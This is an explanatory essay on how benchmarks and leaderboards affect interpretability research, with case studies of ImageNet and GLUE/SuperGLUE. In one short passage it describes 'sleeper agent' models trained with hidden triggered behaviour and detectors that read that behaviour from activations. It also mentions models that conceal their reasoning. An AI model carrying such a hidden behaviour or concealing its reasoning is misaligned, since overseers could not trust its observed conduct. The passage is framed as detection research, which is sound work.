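# How leaderboards influence which questions interpretability research studies

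## Interpretability methods and what a leaderboard rewards

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Much interpretability work has a safety motive. A model could behave well in every test and badly afterwards, and researchers hope that examining its internals would expose the problem in time. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer "largely untested".

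Since about 2024, researchers have built shared tests and public rankings for interpretability methods. They disagree about whether these focus the field's effort or draw it away from the questions that matter for safety.

### The methods

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the layer's activations. Interpreting them one artificial neuron at a time is difficult because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which amounts to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers call the basic units of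 this storage "features".

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For example, to test whether a model represents that a sentence is in French, they record the activations $h$ for many sentences, label each sentence as French or not, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for the French ones. If the probe works on new sentences, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output.

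Probes also find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild a list of activations accurately from only a few features in a large learned dictionary. Researchers then collect the texts on which a feature is most active and guess what it stands for.

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations. Researchers usually add a vector, so that an activation $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ points towards some concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To get a vector for politeness, a researcher can subtract the average activation on rude replies from the average on polite replies.

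A circuit is the subset of a model's components that carries out a particular behavior. To find one, researchers often use patching, which Sharkey and colleagues illustrate with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the model on both, copies one component's activation from the Italian run into the French run, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that component carries information about which country is in the prompt. Researchers discard the components that make no difference, and the rest form a candidate circuit.

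Distributed alignment search (DAS) combines patching with training. It swaps only the part of a component's activation that lies along a small set of directions. Training adjusts those directions until the swap changes the output as a change in the concept itself would. The resulting directions are a candidate for where the model represents the concept. Some researchers argue that this kind of patching can produce a convincing mechanism that the model does not use, but others dispute this finding.

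### Benchmarks, leaderboards and proxies

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules for comparing methods. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a community must adopt it as a shared framework for comparison. A leaderboard is a public ranking of methods by their benchmark scores, and a state-of-the-art claim is the claim that a paper's method has the best score yet.

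Benchmarking began as a way to check on grant recipients. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace it to DARPA, the American defense research agency, which had funded years of grand promises about machine intelligence and could not tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s, the agency began setting competitors concrete problems with public training data and hidden test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that machine learning researchers now justify a new algorithm by an "iron rule", which is that it must beat the state of the art on a relevant benchmark.

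A baseline is a simple or standard method that a new method must beat to be worth using. If a list of forbidden words catches as many toxic messages as an elaborate probe does, there is little reason to use the probe. Barez and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers omit such comparisons. A proxy metric is a number that researchers measure because they cannot measure the property they care about. SAE research, for example, uses sparsity, meaning how few features are active, as a proxy for how easily a human can interpret them. Sharkey and colleagues argue that sparsity stops being a good proxy when it is optimized hard enough. Researchers also use proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on today's models, chosen because success should indicate progress towards a stated safety goal.

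### Goodhart's law

The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory wants explanations that help engineers predict what a model will do on new inputs. Testing this directly is slow, so the laboratory scores each method by the percentage of its explanations that raters find clear. At first, higher clarity scores go with better predictions. Engineers correctly predict 50 cases in 100 using a method that scores 60, and 58 using one that scores 70. Then the laboratory publishes a ranking. One team rewrites its explanations in short, confident sentences without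 caveats, and its score rises from 70 to 85. If the earlier pattern held, engineers would now predict 70 cases correctly, but they predict only 55, down from 58, because the caveats were useful.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the two. The harm from maximizing $M$ depends on how $\xi$ behaves at its extremes. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If very large discrepancies are more common than in a normal distribution, the highest values of $M$ can come more from $\xi$ than from $G$, and raising $M$ can harm the goal. For most interpretability scores, nobody knows which case applies, because finding out would require measuring $G$.

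### From a ranking to a research agenda

Goodhart's law describes how a measure becomes less reliable when people optimize for it. A leaderboard can also change which questions researchers work on, even if nobody games it and its scores stay accurate.

Before a leaderboard exists, two groups can disagree about whether an explanation is good and what it is for. The leaderboard sets a default answer, which can drift far from what anyone needs. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed in 2012 that "legions" of machine learning researchers had chased the best classifier for irises or mushrooms on a standard dataset, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

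A higher score is easy to state in an abstract and easy for a reviewer to check, so a small improvement on a ranked task is a safer way to get published than asking a new question. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about language model leaderboards. All three who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect comparisons with the state of the art. The two who studied human–computer interaction and the two who worked on systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Eight people recruited largely through one university cannot establish much about whole disciplines, but the difference suggests that a leaderboard's influence depends on how a field's reviewers use it.

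Rankings also make methods comparable, which interpretability badly needs. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, circuits by how faithfully they reproduce a behavior, and steering vectors by how much the output changes, although all three can steer a model. A common task would show which steers best. But a leaderboard can include only work that produces a score on its task, which excludes a careful account of one strange behavior in one model.

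Researchers are free to study questions that a leaderboard doesn't score, but they get no credit for it. According to the history that Raji and colleagues draw on, chess led artificial intelligence researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on the search methods that won games and neglect other problems and approaches. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, go further and link the dominance of one benchmark-driven approach to AI's lasting weakness in explainability.

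Redirecting research is not a fault in itself. Sponsors often create benchmarks to attract work to a neglected problem, and the American standards institute NIST spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 for that reason. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls competitive leaderboard climbing the main way machine learning advances, and argues that anyone who accepts the progress as real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. Leaderboards can also lead researchers to study what the rankings leave out. One language researcher whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed looks for topics that leaderboards cover badly, because that is where the new work is.

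### The missing answer key

Hardt's argument rests on fields where somebody could mark the answers. In image classification, a benchmark consists of pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a model $f$ gets the average error

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from the label. The labels may contain mistakes, and the pictures may be unlike those in the world, but a dog is a dog and people can check. The $y_i$ are the ground truth, the known correct answers.

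An explanation of a language model usually has no correct answer $y_i$ to be compared with. Nobody has a list of the features a large model contains, so nobody can count how many of them an SAE found. Researchers haven't even settled what a feature is, a notion Bereska and Gavves call "central yet elusive". Partly for this reason, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have resisted relying on metrics early on.

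Barez and colleagues doubt whether there is always a single right explanation, because several mechanisms, described at different levels of detail, can fit everything that researchers observe. Their example is a set of small networks trained on operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. One team published an explanation of the algorithm that the networks had learned. A later team judged it incomplete and offered another. A third showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. This happened even though experts were working hard on tiny models doing well-defined mathematics. If a benchmark had used the first explanation as its answer key, it would have marked the later, better ones as errors.

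Researchers who still want a score have several options. They can write a simple program, compile it into a network's weights, and test whether a method recovers it. This gives them a known correct answer, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods developed on small artificial models may not carry over to the settings that matter for safety. Researchers can also run an auditing game, in which investigators try to find a goal or flaw that others deliberately trained into a model. They can use a proxy metric such as sparsity. Or they can grade what an explanation lets someone do, such as detect a kind of text or steer a model's reply, rather than the explanation itself. Each option makes a ranking possible by replacing the original question with a related one, and how closely the two are related varies.

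*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, a standard researchers can apply without an answer key. An explanation that correctly predicts how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs has passed a real test, even if a rival explanation would have passed it too.

### Safety-relevant understanding and task performance

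Safety-relevant understanding is knowledge of a model's internals that would change a judgement about whether the model is safe. Task performance is how well a method scores on a defined task, whether or not it explains anything. A steering vector that reliably makes a model write about gardening performs well at its task but doesn't help anyone judge whether the model is safe. A researcher might also work out why a model conceals its reasoning in certain situations and have no score to report.

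Improving a leaderboard score can also produce useful knowledge about a model. In research on "sleeper agents", experimenters trained models with a hidden behavior that appears only when a trigger is present, so ordinary tests miss it. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that this behavior can be detected from the models' activations. A leaderboard could rank such detectors by their hit rates and false alarm rates. If a reliable detector showed that a model was about to switch into its hidden behavior, an engineer would certainly revise their opinion of the model's safety. This knowledge is shallow, since the detector doesn't explain how the behavior works, but a decision about whether to release a model may not require an explanation. Whether effort spent on improving a task score is wasted therefore depends on what a better score would let someone conclude.

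### Diverted effort or a change of topic

Fields often change topic for good reasons. Researchers answer a question, discover that it was confused, or find a better tool. A leaderboard has diverted effort only if researchers left a safety-relevant question because the ranking rewarded other work, even though the question was still open and worth asking.

Raw paper counts are misleading in a growing field because a topic can gain papers while its share of the field shrinks. Suppose that interpretability researchers publish 100 papers in one year, 40 of them on detecting deception, and 300 papers two years later, 60 of them on detecting deception. The number of papers on the topic has grown by half, but the field's output has tripled, so the topic's share has fallen from 40% to 20%. *From inference to prediction* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for machine learning across the sciences.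 It compares the growth of each technique with the growth of the discipline's whole output, and finds that since 2015 linear and logistic regression, which researchers often use to work out how variables relate, have stagnated or fallen below that baseline, while deep learning has outgrown it.

A falling share still does not identify a cause. The 60 "missing" papers might reflect newcomers with other interests, while every original researcher still works on deception. If the leaderboard caused the decline, it should begin after the ranking appears and be steeper where the ranking most influences reviewers and funders than in neighboring areas without one. The state of the abandoned question also matters, because if people left it after solving it or showing that it led nowhere, the leaderboard did not drive them away. Researchers can provide evidence of motive if they report dropping a project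 because it would not produce a competitive score. But interviews, as Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge of their own, record what people perceive and say they do, and do not measure the effect on what gets published or funded. A persuasive case that the leaderboard diverted research would need the testimony and the publication record to agree.

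## Computer vision: ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labeled photographs, sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a database of English words. In 2010, its creators began an annual competition on part of the collection, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. The competition became the standard benchmark for recognizing objects in pictures, and its 2012 results led much of artificial intelligence research to switch to deep neural networks, which have many layers.

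### The challenge and its scores

The main task was classification, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Competitors received about 1.2 million training photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, such as "cowboy boot" or a breed of dog. They ran their programs on 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organizers kept secret. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had only 20 categories and about 20,000 images. To label so many more photographs, the ImageNet organizers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and estimated that 99.7% of the labels were right.

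A photograph often shows several objects but has only one official label. The organizers therefore let a program name five categories for each picture, and counted an error only if none of the five matched. This score is the top-5 error,

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j} d_{ij},$$

where $N$ is the number of test pictures and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if the program's $j$th guess for picture $i$ matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. The organizers also tried counting only the first guess, and a graded measure on which confusing two breeds of dog costs less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures put the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they used only the top-5 error.

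Russakovsky and colleagues give the winning errors up to 2014, and a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives those for 2015 and 2017.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features and a simple classifier | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Hand-designed features and a simple classifier | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Deep network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Several deep networks, averaged | 11.7% |
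| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Deep network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Deep network | 2.25% |

The organizers retired the classification track in 2017. By then the winners had beaten the human error rate of about 5% given in the textbook. That figure comes from one person, who practiced on 500 images and then mislabeled 5.1% of 1,500 test images. A second person, who had practiced on only 100, got 12% wrong. Of the first person's errors, 37% came from confusing similar breeds or species, and another 24% came from not realizing that the right category was on the list. Beating this score therefore depended partly on familiarity with the categories, which included more than 120 kinds of dog.

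### The 2012 result

The winners in 2010 and 2011 trained fairly simple classifiers on features designed by hand. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which learned its features directly from the pixels. The runner-up used the older methods, and its error of 26.2% was almost ten percentage points higher than AlexNet's. Chance could not explain the gap, since resampling the test images moved AlexNet's error by less than half a point either way.

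Most competitors switched to deep networks within a year. The vast majority of entries used them in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The contest also grew, from 21 teams in its first three years combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the deep learning revolution, takes 2013 as its first year. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning that year.

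Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet had nearly the same architecture as LeNet, which LeCun had built in 1989. But graphics cards had made it practical to train a much larger version, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Neural networks had been out of favor, largely because they were hard to train. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma" around them. He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept them, or might never have accepted them. In this case the leaderboard widened the range of ideas that researchers took seriously, because even a reviewer who disliked neural networks had to explain a ten-point lead on a test that everyone understood.

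### Fast progress and fewer approaches

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking first sped the field up and then narrowed it. They interviewed researchers, officials and executives, and estimated how often papers on different machine learning techniques appeared between 1993 and 2018. Publications on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013. Work on the main alternatives, such as decision trees and support vector machines, stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

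Koch and Peterson conclude that the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it let outsiders choose its tasks and agreed to be judged on accuracy. Before benchmarking, rival camps argued about the nature of intelligence without settling much. In 1987, DARPA ran a speech recognition contest between a system of hand-written rules and a statistical model of a type that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and easily the next. Counting correctly transcribed words was a crude measure, but it settled a question that years of debate had not.

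Benchmark competition also narrows research, because the safest route to a state-of-the-art claim is to modify the current leader slightly, and researchers stop getting credit for qualities other than accuracy. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored algorithms that could learn from little data. Tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced it. Explainability also became less of a priority. Decision trees, whose reasoning a person can follow, were fashionable in the 1980s and early 1990s, whereas the large networks that win benchmarks are opaque. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that this opacity made it harder for colleagues to judge the work in other ways, so they relied on benchmarks even more.

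The timing only partly fits this account. Several families of methods flourished together under benchmarking for about 25 years, while their accuracy was similar and reviewers still cared about theory. The field narrowed when one family became far more accurate than the others. Koch and Peterson also point to graphics cards, huge datasets, and companies such as Google and Facebook, which had plenty of both and little reason to explore alternatives. These causes are hard to separate because nobody can observe the same decade without ImageNet.

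Researchers had a good reason to drop the older image classifiers, which were worse at the task. Giving up explainability is more troubling, because nobody had solved the problem or shown that it was a dead end. At a major conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht made a related complaint when they compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that avoiding effective methods because they don't yet have a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them elsewhere. His comparison applies equally well to choosing a research question because it comes with a score.

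### Concentration on a few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured a different kind of narrowing, in the data that researchers use. They drew on Papers With Code, a public catalog of machine learning papers and results. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, and follows the trend from 2015 to 2020. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

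$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, and $n$ is the number of datasets. They then multiplied $G$ by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if all papers use the same one.

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that value if papers used one dataset 70 times and the other three 10 times each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. In the four-dataset example, that rise would take the leading dataset from about 62 uses in 100 to 70. Vision tasks did not differ significantly from the rest, while the rise was weaker in language processing.

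Vision researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks. These accounted for 71.9% of dataset use in the median vision community, compared with 27.4% in language processing. Image generation was the extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers using a dataset designed for that task. Many papers used ImageNet, which was built for object recognition. More than half of the distinct datasets used in the median vision community were made for the task at hand, but researchers used them less than the borrowed ones. A better benchmark will not change what a field studies if everyone still compares results on the old one.

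Koch and colleagues found that twelve institutions, most of them Western, had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the dataset use they could trace. They worry that this lets a few organizations set the research agenda, although they did not test whether it does. They also say that some concentration is healthy, because a benchmark is useful only if many people adopt it, and large datasets are expensive to make. Their data cover which datasets researchers used but not what the researchers were trying to find out, so a paper that uses ImageNet to expose a network's biases counts the same as one that uses it to gain half a point of accuracy.

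More recent but indirect evidence suggests that these habits persist. *AgentExpt* (2025) analyzes 108,825 AI papers and finds that the reuse rate for baselines has stayed above 70% in recent years, sometimes exceeding 85%. But this figure covers AI as a whole, and heavy reuse does not necessarily mean that researchers all reuse the same few baselines. *LAND* (2026) looks at datasets for neuromorphic computing, a neighboring field that models its hardware on the brain. Most papers introducing such a dataset cite only one earlier dataset, a pattern that held from 2015 to 2025 and may have become more common after 2022. However, citations between dataset papers do not reliably show which datasets other researchers use. The 2021 estimates, which end in 2020, remain the more direct evidence for vision.

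### A new test set

Machine learning researchers put their test data online and tuned their models against it for years, although statisticians advise keeping test data locked away. This is why *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". If ImageNet scores had risen because networks were adapting to the specific test images, much of the progress would have been illusory, a clear case of Goodhart's law.

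Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by making a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They followed the original method closely, taking photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. They showed each candidate to at least ten Mechanical Turk workers and recorded what fraction agreed that it belonged to its category. Then they chose pictures so that the level of agreement resembled that of the old set, and tested models from about a decade of research on them.

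Every model did worse. Accuracy on the first guess fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. On the more lenient top-5 measure it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet was 64th on both sets, and one version of ResNet was 21st on both. A straight line describes the relationship well:

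$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

Two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old pictures should therefore score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the better model's lead grows from 10 points to about 11. If the later models' scores had come from years of tuning on the old pictures, their lead should have shrunk.

Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. When they picked the photographs on which workers agreed most, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. All their selection rules produced correctly labeled pictures, yet average accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on the rule, roughly the gap between the best and worst networks they tested that were newer than AlexNet. They could not rule out a kind of overfitting that affects every model equally.

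The strongest defense of leaderboards is that their purpose is to rank models, and ImageNet's rankings usually held up on new photographs that nobody had tuned for, even after years of competition that should have made them unreliable. The accuracy figures themselves, such as 83%, turned out to depend on small choices about which photographs to include. The rankings are also informative beyond ImageNet. Recht and colleagues cite work by Kornblith and colleagues, who retrained ImageNet models on other image collections and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better there too.

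Very small differences are less trustworthy. The model that ranked first on the old pictures came third on the new ones, and the model that ranked fourth came first, although both scored 72.2% on the new pictures, with a margin of error of almost a point. Many state-of-the-art claims rest on gaps of this size. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, cites evidence that random variation between training runs can exceed a reported gain, and that the winner often depends on which test set researchers choose. The latter is compatible with the ImageNet result, because Recht and colleagues changed the pictures but kept the task.

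For the same reason, their experiment cannot show whether the task was a good choice. Both ImageNet test sets score models on sorting Flickr photographs into the same 1,000 categories, and the order of the models could be just as stable if those categories were useless. The scores also don't depend on how a network identifies an object. A network that recognizes cows by the grass around them would keep its rank on the new pictures as long as the new cows were also standing on grass.

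### Visualization and a better score

A few researchers did look inside the winning networks, and they could use the leaderboard to show that this was worthwhile. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) argued that without knowing why these networks work, designing better ones comes down to trial and error. To see what a single activation responds to, they developed a method that runs a photograph through a trained network, sets all but one activation in a layer to zero, and then reverses the network's operations layer by layer back to pixels. The resulting image shows the pattern in the photograph that caused the activation.

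Zeiler and Fergus found two faults when they visualized AlexNet's features. The first-layer filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the picture, picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between. The second layer contained distortions because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time and skipped too much. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 pixels square to 7 and halved the step to two pixels. A single network's top-5 error fell from 18.1%, in their reproduction of AlexNet, to 16.5%. A combination of six networks reached 14.8%, the best published result at the time.

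The visualizations may not account for all of this. The new network also had denser connections in its middle layers, and the six-network combination included a network with larger middle layers. Still, Zeiler later won the 2013 challenge as Clarifai, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the architecture of the winning networks came from the same technique.

Researchers still cite this early example of interpretability justified by a leaderboard score. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) uses it to answer the complaint that interpretability never improves models. Potts wants the field to look for more methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement, but admits that this "runs the risk of narrowing the overall mission of the field".

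Zeiler and Fergus's paper shows what such a focus could miss. They slid a gray square across photographs to see which parts the network depended on. Its confidence in the right answer usually fell sharply when the square covered the object, which suggests that it relied on the object and not just the scenery. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, however, hiding the dog's face changed the answer to "tennis ball". They also found a feature that responded to seemingly unrelated photographs, and visualization showed that it was detecting grass in the background. These findings would matter to someone deciding whether to trust the network, but they did not lower its error rate.

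## Language processing: from GLUE to Chatbot Arena

Language researchers ran shared contests in translation, question answering and other tasks for decades before they had one general ranking. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine existing tests of English into the General Language Understanding Evaluation. They wanted to encourage models that apply what they learn about language across tasks, instead of a separate system for each task. Raji and colleagues describe how the field came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress.

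### Nine tasks, one score

A model's rank on GLUE depended on the plain average of its task scores,

$$S = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9} s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the score on task $k$, often the percentage of correct answers. Every task counted equally, although one had 391,000 test questions and another had 146.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowdworkers to find out how well people do on GLUE. The workers practiced each task on 20 examples and then labeled up to 500 test questions. The majority answer of five workers counted as the human answer. The best model at the time was BigBird, a variant of Google's language model BERT.

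| Task | What the test asks | Crowdworkers | BigBird, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a movie review positive? | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences? | 92.7 | 89.3 |
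| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to the question? | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI | What does the pronoun refer to? | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | | **87.1** | **83.9** |
| Average without WNLI | | 85.9 | 86.2 |

When GLUE launched, the top score was 70.0. By early July 2019, little more than a year later, the top model scored 88.4, higher than the crowdworkers.

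Nangia and Bowman had warned that their human baseline was conservative. BERT learned the Quora task from 364,000 examples, while the workers saw 20, and Nangia and Bowman struggled to write instructions that matched the task's labels. When they trained BERT on only 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. On questions where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and the fully trained BERT scored 83.5. Some of the models' advantage therefore came from learning how a dataset's annotators tended to label examples.

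### The benchmark lottery

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues argued in 2021 that benchmarking is partly a "benchmark lottery", in which a method can look superior because of the tasks someone happened to choose. On GLUE, for example, crowdworkers beat BigBird by 3.2 points over all nine tasks. Leaving out WNLI removes their clear win and puts BigBird ahead by 0.3 points, though that lead is uncertain because BigBird was tested on a revised version of QNLI, on which BERT had scored 1.6 points higher than on the original.

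Including WNLI and leaving it out are both defensible. WNLI consists of puzzles such as deciding what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Experts designed them to defeat simple statistical methods, which is a good reason to include them. But the task had only 634 training examples, no model on the leaderboard had beaten the strategy of always giving the more common answer, and BERT's developers left it out as "problematic".

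Researchers then found a way to generate extra training data for WNLI, and by July accuracy had reached 90.4%. That improvement adds 2.8 points to a nine-task average. Between late May and early July, the top GLUE score rose by 4.5 points, which took models past the human baseline. Extra data for a task with 146 test questions may therefore account for more than half of that rise.

### SuperGLUE

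GLUE's creators had already prepared a harder successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They invited proposals for new tasks and received about 30. They discarded tasks that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without extensive training, and ended up with eight. People averaged 89.8 and the best BERT-based system averaged 71.5. The creators expected this gap to be hard to close.

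The gap between models and humans on SuperGLUE closed in less than two years. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reported that models had effectively reached the ceiling on all eight tasks. Bowman had helped build both GLUE and SuperGLUE. SuperGLUE's human scores were again a weak reference point, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that they are unreliable.

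The two leaderboards encouraged what their designers wanted. Researchers moved to large models trained once on huge amounts of text and then adapted to many tasks, an approach that led to today's chatbots. GLUE also came with a tool for studying a separate question, whether the models understood language in the way the benchmarks' names suggested.

### The diagnostic set

GLUE also included 1,100 handmade examples that had no effect on the ranking, which Wang and colleagues offered "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool". They edited real sentences so that each example tested a particular feature of language, such as double negation or common-sense knowledge. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the reverse doesn't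 hold. They tagged each example with the features it tested, so researchers could see what kinds of reasoning a model got wrong.

Everyone who submitted a model had to run it on these examples, and the website showed the results next to the leaderboard. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, six language researchers scored 0.80. In mid-2019, the leaderboard ranked the best models above people, but models reached only 0.42 on these examples. They had improved on double negation but did worse than chance on sentences with "or". The comparison favors people somewhat, because GLUE's main human baseline comes from crowdworkers rather than experts, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

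Researchers could therefore see a model's weaknesses on the same website as its rank, but competing teams had little reason to work on them. For example, SuperGLUE included an unranked test for gender bias called Winogender, which uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a pronoun is male or female to check whether a model's answer changes. Competitors had to run it before they could see their other test results, but Bowman and Dahl found that a large majority of papers reporting those results left out the Winogender score.

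### High scores from shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, investigated how models got high scores on MNLI, the largest of GLUE's entailment tasks. They suspected that models mostly checked whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This shortcut usually works in MNLI's training data, where they found 2,158 examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it.

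McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The shortcuts give the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. They called the test set HANS and ran four models on it.

BERT, the best of them, had scored 84.1% on MNLI. On HANS it averaged about 98% on the templates where the shortcuts work and about 12% on those where they fail, where guessing would have given 50%. When the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT was wrong every time. A single average over all of HANS would have been about 55%, which looks like guessing and would not have shown that the errors followed a rule. People found HANS difficult too, with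 crowdworkers at 76% and linguists at 97%, but the crowdworkers did equally well whether or not the shortcuts worked.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar examples to the training data. BERT now did very well on HANS, but its MNLI score rose by only 0.3 points. The MNLI scores of two of the other models fell, one of them from 72.4% to 66.0%. A team competing on MNLI would have gained almost nothing by fixing the flaw, and might have dropped in the ranking.

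The extra training did not fully teach the models to reason about sentences. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some of the templates from training, BERT handled some of these but scored 0% on others. They also cite evidence that BERT could tell subjects from objects beforehand, and conclude that it probably had the information but had not learned to apply it to entailment. Neither the leaderboard nor HANS can show whether this is right, because both measure only answers. Still, McCoy and colleagues needed a prominent benchmark to challenge. Their result mattered because so many people took MNLI scores as a sign of understanding.

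### Costs and repairs

Accuracy is also only part of what makes a model worth using. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, apply the economic idea of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a product, to leaderboards. An improvement counts on a leaderboard only if it changes a model's rank, and size, speed and energy use don't count at all. Users benefit from any gain in accuracy, but they are also affected by how large, slow or energy-intensive a model is, and they care whether it is fair and handles unusual inputs well.

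Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give an example in which a simple word-counting method gets 78% on a task, an older neural network gets 81%, and a large BERT-based model gets 92%. Many users would welcome a small, fast model that gets 85%, but it would not top the leaderboard. Their paper also describes a well-known entailment leaderboard where most entries were large models with more than 85% accuracy.

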